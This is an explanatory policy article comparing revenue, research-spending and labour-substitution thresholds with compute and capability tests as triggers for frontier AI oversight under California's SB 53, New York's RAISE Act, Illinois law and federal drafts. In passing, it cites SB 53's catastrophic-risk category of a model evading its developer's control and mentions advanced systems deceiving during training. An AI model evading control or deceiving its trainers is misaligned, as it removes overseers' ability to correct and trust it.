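# Economic-value measures versus capability measures as triggers for AI oversight

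## What an oversight trigger is and how to judge one

An oversight trigger is the rule in a government's law or an AI company's policy that determines who owes extra duties for the most powerful AI systems and when those duties start. It compares a measured quantity with a set value, and a duty begins when the quantity passes that value. A developer may then have to publish a safety plan, test a model before release, report accidents or hold a model back. Laws and policies need triggers because these duties take time and money, and most AI software could not plausibly cause a disaster.

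Rule-makers can base a trigger on several quantities. Economic-value measures count money or work: what a developer earns or spends, how much human labour its systems replace, or what share of people's paid tasks they could do. Capability evaluations test directly whether a model can do dangerous things, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Most AI rules so far have started from a third quantity, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

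The best quantity to use depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to prevent catastrophic harm needs a quantity that gives warning of that harm. AI's effects on jobs and markets raise separate policy questions, and a measure that suits those questions may work poorly for preventing catastrophe.

### The parts of a trigger

Thresholds like this are common in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, gives two American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

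A complete trigger specifies what quantity is measured, the threshold value, who measures it, when it is measured and what duty follows. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), illustrates all five parts. The act covers any developer of a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training compute, including any later fine-tuning, exceeds 10^26 operations (FLOP). Developers measure their own compute, since the act appoints no outside measurer. A company falls under the act early, once it has begun training with the intention of using that much compute. Its duties include publishing a transparency report with each new model and telling the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

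That is a scope trigger, which decides who comes under the act at all. An action trigger decides when a developer already under the act must do something more, such as add safeguards or delay a release. The legislature wrote SB 53's scope trigger itself but left each large company to write its own action triggers. Frontier developers with group revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards they apply depending on the results.

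California may take some of that freedom back. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the governor's office published in November 2026. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would change who sets the value, who measures, and how heavy the duty is, without requiring a new quantity.

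A scope trigger doesn't need to be as accurate as an action trigger. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a crude proxy for risk should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, and that burdensome, definitive duties should wait for a more precise measure. A revenue test could therefore be a sensible way to decide who should file a report, even if it is a poor way to decide when a release should wait.

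Even the scope of oversight remains unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the design decisions California faces. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that US states and other countries still disagreed on key definitions.

### Four families of measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities a rule could use into four families.

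| Family | What it describes | Possible AI measure | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer properties | The company | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer employees are exempt from some workplace-injury logs |
| Cost properties | The resources that went into the model | Training compute, or its price | Plants need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of air pollution a year |
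| Model properties | The model itself | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact properties | The model's reach and effects after release | Number of commercial users | Platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny |

Measures of economic value fall under several of the four categories rather than forming their own. Revenue is a property of the developer. Spending on a training run belongs with cost, and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a floor of $100 million in training cost. Labour substitution, meaning AI doing work that people were or would have been paid to do, can be observed only when a system is in use, so it belongs with impact.

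Task exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. It is harder to classify than capability evaluations, which clearly measure properties of a model. Task exposure also depends on what models can do, but its tasks come from paid work and may not include the dangerous ones.

Drafters can combine different kinds of measures. A proposed initiative on the California Attorney General's website, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists company valuation, capital raised, research spending, AI revenue, training compute and headcount, and adds a requirement about what the company's systems can do.

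Bommasani and colleagues propose, as a default, choosing the family of thresholds that fits the purpose of the regulation. A legislature that wants to shelter start-ups can use headcount or revenue. One that wants to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities can use the results of tests for those capabilities. If legislators are worried about large-scale disruption from wide adoption, a measure of impact fits better.

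On that rule capability evaluations start ahead when the aim is to prevent catastrophe. An economic measure has to earn its place as a stand-in, by rising when the danger rises. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that generic company-level measures would do so. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves small by headcount. A test of company size might also sweep in giants from other industries that were only trying AI out. (Labour measures got no such examination, since AI's effects on work lay outside the study's remit.)

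Three months later, SB 53 still included a company-level measure, the revenue threshold for large developers. The threshold's purpose makes it look less like a rejection of the advice. In its findings, the legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the act directs future reviewers to keep the category fitted to "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is used here to sort companies by what they can afford, which doesn't require assuming that it also sorts them by how dangerous their models are.

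### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53 also puts the purpose into legal form. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
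- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

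The definition excludes job losses, however many there are, and harm that accumulates slowly over many small incidents. A cyberattack that a human criminal directs from start to finish does not meet the second condition, even if the model does most of the technical work.

The definition also covers only frontier models. If a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP helped someone release a pathogen, the event would not count as a catastrophic risk under the act, because the definition of the harm includes the scope trigger. To find what the trigger misses, one must therefore consider the same harms from any model. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may require further legislation.

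### Three practical tests

A measure can fit the purpose and still be unusable. Bommasani and colleagues highlight three practical considerations: determination time, measurability and external verifiability.

Determination time is the point at which the quantity first becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can't get evaluation results until there is a model to evaluate, and it learns the model's effects on the world only after release. Early knowledge lets companies prepare. Determination time also limits what a rule can demand, since a developer that discovers after release that it was in scope can hardly go back and take more care over its training data. When training begins, a company already knows its exact revenue for the previous year, but that figure gives little information about the new model.

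Measurability covers both how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on how to measure it. Without agreement, a rule can stall while the parties argue over method. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts an objective count of operations with the broad definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which depended on whether a model performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious security risk. Nobody can determine with comparable certainty whether a model meets that definition.

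External verifiability is whether anyone other than the developer can check if the trigger has been met. An earlier AI rule in New York let firms decide whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance," in which firms published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or breaking the rule.

Experts differ on which measures pass this last test. Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders can rerun a risk evaluation, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, observe that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing anything proprietary, while checking capabilities may require sensitive access to the model. Both can be right, because what outsiders can check depends on their access. Anyone can test a publicly available model, but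 only invited testers can test an unreleased one. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to confirm how much compute it used.

California has since written versions of all three tests into law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The statute gives preference to determinations that are earlier, simpler and easier to verify. The department must also consider two new criteria: similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

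The criteria include a weaker version of the rule that a trigger should fit its purpose. The department must keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" and at well-resourced firms. Apart from a general reference to the act's purposes, the criteria don't require it to consider how often a definition catches or misses models that could cause a catastrophe. The preference for early and simple answers also favours compute and revenue over capability evaluations, whose results arrive only after training. The review covers only the three definitions that set the act's scope, which don't include the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks.

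The department can only recommend, so the numbers stay in force until the legislature amends them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the risk of delay with US export controls from the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to provide a way to replace the metric as well as the number.

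### False positives and false negatives

A trigger can produce a false positive, which imposes a duty on a developer or model that could not have caused a catastrophe, or a false negative, which exempts one that could. Legal writers call rules prone to the first error overinclusive and rules prone to the second underinclusive. Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other, since a lower compute threshold covers more of the harmless models and a higher one exempts more of the dangerous ones. To reduce both errors at once, a rule needs to use a quantity that correlates more closely with the danger.

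A false negative can do more harm than a false positive. A false positive means compliance work, perhaps a late product, and some of a regulator's attention, and the authorities can usually correct it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows a provider to show that a model above its compute threshold poses no systemic risk. A false negative may lead to deaths, which later changes to the rules cannot undo.

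Suppose a duty costs C, the chance of a catastrophe without it is p, the harm would be H, and the duty would avert a fraction r of that harm. On average, the duty is worth its cost when p × r × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C ÷ (r × H). For example, a testing duty that costs $5 million and would avert half of a $1 billion loss, the minimum in SB 53's definition, is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. If the loss would be $100 billion, the chance only has to be above 1 in 10,000.

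By the same calculation, a delay that costs $5 billion and averts half of the loss is never worth it for a $1 billion loss, and is worth it for the $100 billion loss only if the chance of that loss exceeds 10 per cent. A scope trigger that leads only to reports and tests should therefore err towards catching too much, while an action trigger that can stop a release needs much better evidence.

False positives can also lead to false negatives. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017. A regulator with 200 reports to read may overlook the one that matters. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem in deciding when to legislate, which they call an evidence dilemma. Acting too soon risks entrenching policies that do not work, while acting too late leaves society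 exposed. The difference in harm favours acting soon, but a badly chosen measure can still miss dangerous models for years.

### Training compute, the usual starting point

Lawmakers turned to training compute largely because it does well on the practical tests. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 such chips about a year. Developers budget for a run of that size before starting it, and they can estimate the total compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of training data.

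The two values in common use, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, reflect where the frontier stood in 2023 and 2024. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. By most estimates GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had already passed that level, so the rule covered the best models of the day. Executive Order 14110 chose 10^26, higher than any known model at the time, to catch the next generation, whose abilities nobody could yet predict. President Trump revoked the order, but SB 53 uses the same number. No particular danger is known to begin at either value. Models also soon pass a threshold set above the frontier, because the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

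Compute is an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. More efficient algorithms further weaken the connection between compute and risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

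In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and it is unclear how much of the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total. Developers can also improve a model's performance by having it do more computation while it works on an answer, which leaves its training compute unchanged.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, and Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic about them, but both recommend much the same role for compute. It can serve as a first filter that is easy to apply and selects models for closer examination, but a rule should not rely on it alone.

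## Revenue and spending thresholds

Under SB 53, training compute determines whether a company counts as a frontier developer, and revenue determines how extensive its obligations are. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York and Illinois have since enacted nearly the same definition, and a draft bill in Congress also uses it.

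### The California test, clause by clause

A company's revenue matters under the act only if the company is a frontier developer. For example, a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no obligations under the act until it begins training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Gross revenue is income from sales before subtracting costs. A developer with $600 million in sales and $5 billion in losses therefore counts as large, while one that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing does not, because investment isn't revenue. The act doesn't limit the count to income from AI or from California. It also doesn't define the term further, which leaves some room for argument. For example, a developer that sells through a cloud company might book the customer's whole payment as revenue, or only the share it keeps.

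Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The act adds their revenues to the developer's own, so a laboratory with no sales counts as large from the start if it belongs to a rich group. The act doesn't define "control". *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, describes affiliates as "potentially including major investors". That seems too broad for most venture investors, since an ordinary minority stake doesn't give control. It is less clear whether a cloud company has control if it owns a large stake and also supplies the chips. Counting a single big backer as an affiliate could move a young developer into the higher tier, since the backer may have revenue far above $500 million.

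The statute measures revenue over a single calendar year, so a developer's status can change every January and always lags behind its current sales. Steptoe paraphrases the period as the "preceding fiscal year", which may not match the calendar year. Companies usually audit their accounts by financial year, so one whose books close in June would have to combine halves of two sets of accounts to get the right figure.

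### What the revenue line decides

The duties on each side of the line, from AGORA's copy of the act, are as follows.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
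| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false claim about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false claim about following the framework |
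| Employees who raise concerns | Don't retaliate; give notice of their rights | Run an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The first row matters most for preventing a catastrophe. Under California's act, a financial threshold determines which developers count as large, and only large developers must set out how they test for dangerous capabilities. A smaller developer with an equally capable model has no duty under the act to assess catastrophic risk.

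The last row means that a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident but faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so. This requirement is backed by much weaker enforcement than the protection against retaliation, because employees can still sue a smaller developer that retaliates against them, and a court can award legal fees or order the company to stop.

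### How the figure rose and spread

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the increase to $500 million among several amendments that answered "opposition concerns". Other amendments removed independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and gave frontier developers below the revenue threshold lighter transparency reporting requirements. They also removed the attorney general's proposed power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered.

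The $500 million revenue threshold came out of negotiations over regulatory burden. It may work well for deciding which companies can bear the paperwork, but no known danger begins at that level of revenue.

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, used a spending test. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for training such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Negotiators then replaced that test with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

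The change moved some developers down a tier. A developer that had spent $150 million on training compute but had few customers would have been large under the first version but is an ordinary frontier developer under the second. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* again reserves civil penalties for large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also makes large developers share the cost of the office that oversees them. Revenue is a good criterion for assigning that cost because it helps identify companies that can pay.

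Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement, and privately held ones must name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. That list could help the state identify a developer's affiliates. California's act provides no comparable way to identify them.

Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The revenue test is the same, including its coverage of affiliates and its use of the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Meeting the test has heavier consequences in Illinois, because large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or, under the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures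 Act*, 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. The $500 million revenue threshold hasn't changed, but more now depends on it. In Illinois it determines whether a developer's safety work gets an outside audit. That is a heavy duty to base on a crude proxy if one accepts Heim and Koessler's advice that such proxies should trigger only light ones. However, an audit doesn't hold back a release, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford one.

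On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would place binding requirements on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft also has a second revenue threshold that none of the states has. A company would need more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

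That lower line matters because the draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws like those of California, New York and Illinois most. Today, a developer with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents to California. If the draft became law and displaced the state acts, that developer would probably have no duty to report them to anyone.

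In July Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the longer draft. It too would vary developers' duties with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

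### The case for revenue

Revenue has practical advantages. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and private ones usually keep accounts that a regulator could demand. Checking a sales figure costs little and requires neither access to a model nor knowledge of how developers train one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a similar point about company measures in general, arguing that legislators and regulators, who are mostly generalists, will find it easier to follow changes in the leading companies than in the leading models.

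Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue more fully for revenue in particular in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so stands to gain when a law exempts them. This financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

They want to spare what they call "Little Tech" from duties that legislators intend for large platforms. They argue that thresholds based on training cost fail to do this because several developers may share in building a model. If one company spends $10 million refining a model that another spent $40 million on, the first company's model could count as costing $10 million or $50 million. They cite a model that DeepSeek made by refining Meta's Llama with material from DeepSeek's own larger model. They estimate that the final training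 run for the refined model cost under $1,000, that the research behind it very likely cost millions, and that the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all of both companies' related research.

Revenue avoids that puzzle, since each company's sales belong to it alone. A company with large sales can also afford lawyers and auditors. On this view, a developer should be free to experiment until it succeeds in the market, and should then take on heavier duties.

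The case for revenue thresholds is good on administration but weaker on ability to pay. Appenzeller and Perault concede that training is so expensive that even a company with substantial revenue may have little to spare. Revenue can also understate what a company can afford. A start-up with billions from investors and no product can easily pay for a safety team, despite having little or no revenue.

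Even the argument for protecting small firms is weaker here than in most of the software industry. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a final training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 88 million chip-hours, which would cost $88 million at an assumed price of $1 an hour. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's development cost comes before the final run. At that upper limit, the total would be near $900 million. A company that can raise that much can probably afford to document how it tests for dangerous capabilities.

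Those sums will shrink, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's compute trigger was that cheaper computing would bring more and more developers under the law. They note that a later amendment added the $100 million cost floor in response. The revenue threshold in SB 53 serves the same purpose. It will protect more small companies each year, though some of them may come to have models capable of serious harm.

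### Whether revenue tracks danger

Appenzeller and Perault object that compute and cost thresholds are based on "math and money" rather than the harms regulation seeks to prevent. The same objection applies to revenue thresholds, since revenue is not a harm either. The case for using revenue depends on whether it rises with the danger closely enough to stand in for it.

Revenue has some connection to risk, because sales pay for the next training run and reflect how widely people use a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a frontier system with hundreds of millions of users to a large bank. An attacker who tricks or corrupts such a system could make businesses and public agencies fail all at once, even if the model has no special capacity for mass harm. A company's sales are a fair rough guide to the risk of such failures. They are not a good guide to the risk that a model helps someone make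 a biological weapon, since one capable user is enough, or that it escapes its developer's control before anyone has bought access to it.

A company's revenue is only loosely related to how capable its models are. Meta reported revenue of about $200 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. Anthropic, which mainly sells access to its models, earned less than a tenth as much, but its best models are more capable than Meta's. Both companies are far above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, so the law sensibly puts them in the same tier. But a rule that scaled duties with revenue would impose heavier duties on Meta, even though its models are weaker.

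Setting a threshold too high can defeat the purpose of the rule. Appenzeller and Perault think a revenue threshold of $100 billion, taken from a proposal in Texas, would still separate start-ups from larger providers. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close to that revenue in 2025, so the threshold would have exempted two of the leading developers while covering Meta and Google. Appenzeller and Perault also point to thresholds that members of Congress wrote for laws about market power. A $100 billion threshold might suit such a law, but it would offer almost no protection against catastrophe.

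Bommasani and colleagues, the working group that advised California, had warned that generic measures of company size would cover large companies that don't warrant oversight and miss small, capable developers such as DeepSeek. SB 53 addresses the first problem by also requiring a frontier model. This doesn't solve the second problem, because the full duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. Adding a revenue threshold therefore can't bring in any dangerous developer that the compute threshold misses, and it may exempt a few more.

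A revenue threshold can still be a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but SB 53 also uses it to determine which developers must look for danger, and it is poorly suited to that.

### Research spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep the focus on companies but change the measure. Under their approach, which they call entity-based regulation, the law would cover a developer because of its characteristics as an organisation. Its duties would then extend to all its risky activities, including how it guards its research secrets and vets its staff.

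Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American law often regulates drugs product by product, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial institutions as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Rules about the properties of particular models would not cover a developer that carelessly lets a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or an insider who sabotages a developer's safety-critical systems.

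They also think model-based triggers are becoming hard to apply. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. To count compute, legislators would also have to decide whether to include the computing that generates artificial training data, or the part of a training run that fails and has to start again, and different states might decide differently.

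SB 53's revenue tier only partly addresses these objections. The tier applies to companies, but a company's framework has to cover only its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large developer's equivalent of o1-mini could therefore be left out of the framework, even though the act clearly covers the developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer illustrative wording in two parts. The first defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of giving them broad abilities that match or exceed typical human cognition. The second covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend more than that this year. They say legislators could choose another amount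 or count only spending on compute.

A developer has to buy or rent chips, pay researchers and train a model before it has anything to sell, and it may do this for years on investors' money. A spending threshold can therefore apply earlier than a revenue threshold. The second half of the wording brings the date forward again, since a developer comes under the law in the year it plans to spend the money. Spending also has a closer causal link to capability than revenue does, because it buys the things that make models capable, and a spending threshold doesn't count advertising income inside the same group.

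A threshold based on a company's total annual research spending also avoids the main objection that Appenzeller and Perault raise against cost thresholds. They show that it is hard to divide the cost of one model among several developers, and a company-wide total doesn't require this. The total also includes the failed experiments and early research that the price of a final run leaves out. Their remaining objection is that a spending test catches well-funded start-ups, but a test meant to prevent catastrophe should catch them.

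The price is a loss of certainty. Sales are a standard line in a company's accounts, while "covered" research spending depends on a judgement about aims. Two honest accountants could disagree over the salary of an engineer who spends half the week improving a chatbot and half on the next model. Plans are harder still to check, since they sit in internal budgets that change. (For companies that split themselves up to stay below the line, Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on existing legal doctrines that look through such arrangements.)

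Three hypothetical developers illustrate how widely the tests' results can differ. The first is a start-up with $20 million in revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, including $600 million on computing for a model well above 10^26 FLOP. The second belongs to a retail group with $50 billion in revenue and spends $300 million a year, including $120 million on computing for one model just above 10^26 FLOP. The third is an efficient laboratory with $60 million in revenue that spends $80 million a year and trains a model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

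| Test | Well-funded start-up | Retail group's AI arm | Efficient laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Large, full duties | Outside |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Large | Large | Outside |
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside | Large | Outside |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Covered | Outside | Outside |

The start-up poses a greater concern for catastrophe prevention than the retailer because of its spending, but the two revenue tests give it fewer duties than the retailer, or none. No test in the table covers the efficient laboratory, however capable its model turns out to be.

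Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and that regulating the biggest spenders may then not be enough. They argue that such regulation would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would continue to pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training, and society would still need to understand them.

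That is a fair defence of covering the big spenders, but it still leaves out developers behind the frontier. The two authors say they "do not have any very good answer" for these developers. A second company-based scheme might cover them if only a manageable number of firms posed the risk. Beyond that, they mention strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models, which they think would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

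In a footnote, they also allow that the law might reasonably cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much the developer spends. They would write such a trigger cautiously, because experts still disagree about which capabilities should count and what evidence would show that a model has them.

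## Labour substitution as a trigger

Labour substitution occurs when AI does work that people would otherwise be paid to do. A trigger based on substitution would impose duties once AI had taken over a set amount of that work. Unlike revenue and research spending, which describe the developer, substitution happens elsewhere in the economy. The trigger is appealing because a system that can do much of what people do for a living is plainly powerful, and people can grasp the idea without understanding FLOP.

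### What counts as substitution

Suppose a translation agency buys AI software that drafts its contract translations. The agency has automated a task, but its translators may keep their jobs and revise the drafts. If the agency dismisses a translator, the cause might be the software, a lost client or a plan to cut costs. If a translator retires and the agency leaves the post empty because the software can cover it, AI has replaced paid work without a layoff. A translator who uses the software only to look up terms becomes more productive while still doing all the translating.

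An automated task counts as substitution if the agency would otherwise have paid someone to do it. A vacant post counts if AI does the work. A dismissal counts only if AI took over the person's work, and a productivity gain counts only to the extent that it reduces the hours of human work the agency would have paid for.

None of this determines what happens to employment. Suppose the agency has 100 translators who each finish one document in an eight-hour day, for a total of 100 documents a day. The software then takes over tasks that make up half of that time, so each document needs only four hours of human work.

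| Documents ordered per day afterwards | Translators needed | Change in jobs | Hours a day AI works | Hours a day AI takes from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −50 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 300 | 150 | +50 | 1,200 | 400 |

Substitution, shown in the last column, is the same in all three cases, while employment halves, holds steady or rises by half. Without the software, customers would have ordered 100 documents, and the agency would have paid people for the 400 hours that AI now spends on those documents. The rest of AI's hours go into documents that nobody would have ordered without the software.

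If AI takes over a share *a* of the working time, employment stays level when output grows by *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). Output must double if AI automates half the work, and rise to ten times its original level if AI automates 90 per cent. Whether output grows that much depends on prices and on how buyers respond. Suppose AI takes over half the work at an agency with 100 translators. If wages are the agency's only cost, the software is almost free and customers get the whole saving, the price halves. If wages make up only half the price, the price falls by just a quarter, but orders would still have to double to keep all 100 translators employed.

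A trigger based on job losses would activate only in the top row. To measure substitution itself, a regulator would need to know how many documents customers would have ordered at the old price, and that figure can't be worked out from the agency's records.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known attempt to attach consequences to this idea is a private contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies put that definition almost word for word into their agreement. The agreement became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

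Much depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved it, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019, OpenAI had described the deal as a licence for some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

The definition concerns what a system could do, so a system could in principle meet it before any employer had replaced anyone. It is also hard to apply, because "most" work could mean most occupations, working hours or wages, and "outperform" could mean doing the work better or more cheaply. The standard also shifts as AI improves. If software makes translation almost free, translation shrinks as a share of economically valuable work, and people move into work that AI does badly. A system could then outperform people at most of the work of 2018 but not at most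 of today's work.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. Willison quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this threshold was added to the definition based on work. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

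A profit figure measures a system's commercial success rather than the work it can do, although it looks more exact than a phrase about work. A modest system with a billion paying users might earn $100 billion, while a far more capable one might earn little if rivals sold something similar at cost. The word "ability" also brings back the judgement that the figure was meant to remove, because someone has to forecast what a system could earn.

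The two companies had opposite interests in that judgement. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation and falls far short of most economically valuable work.

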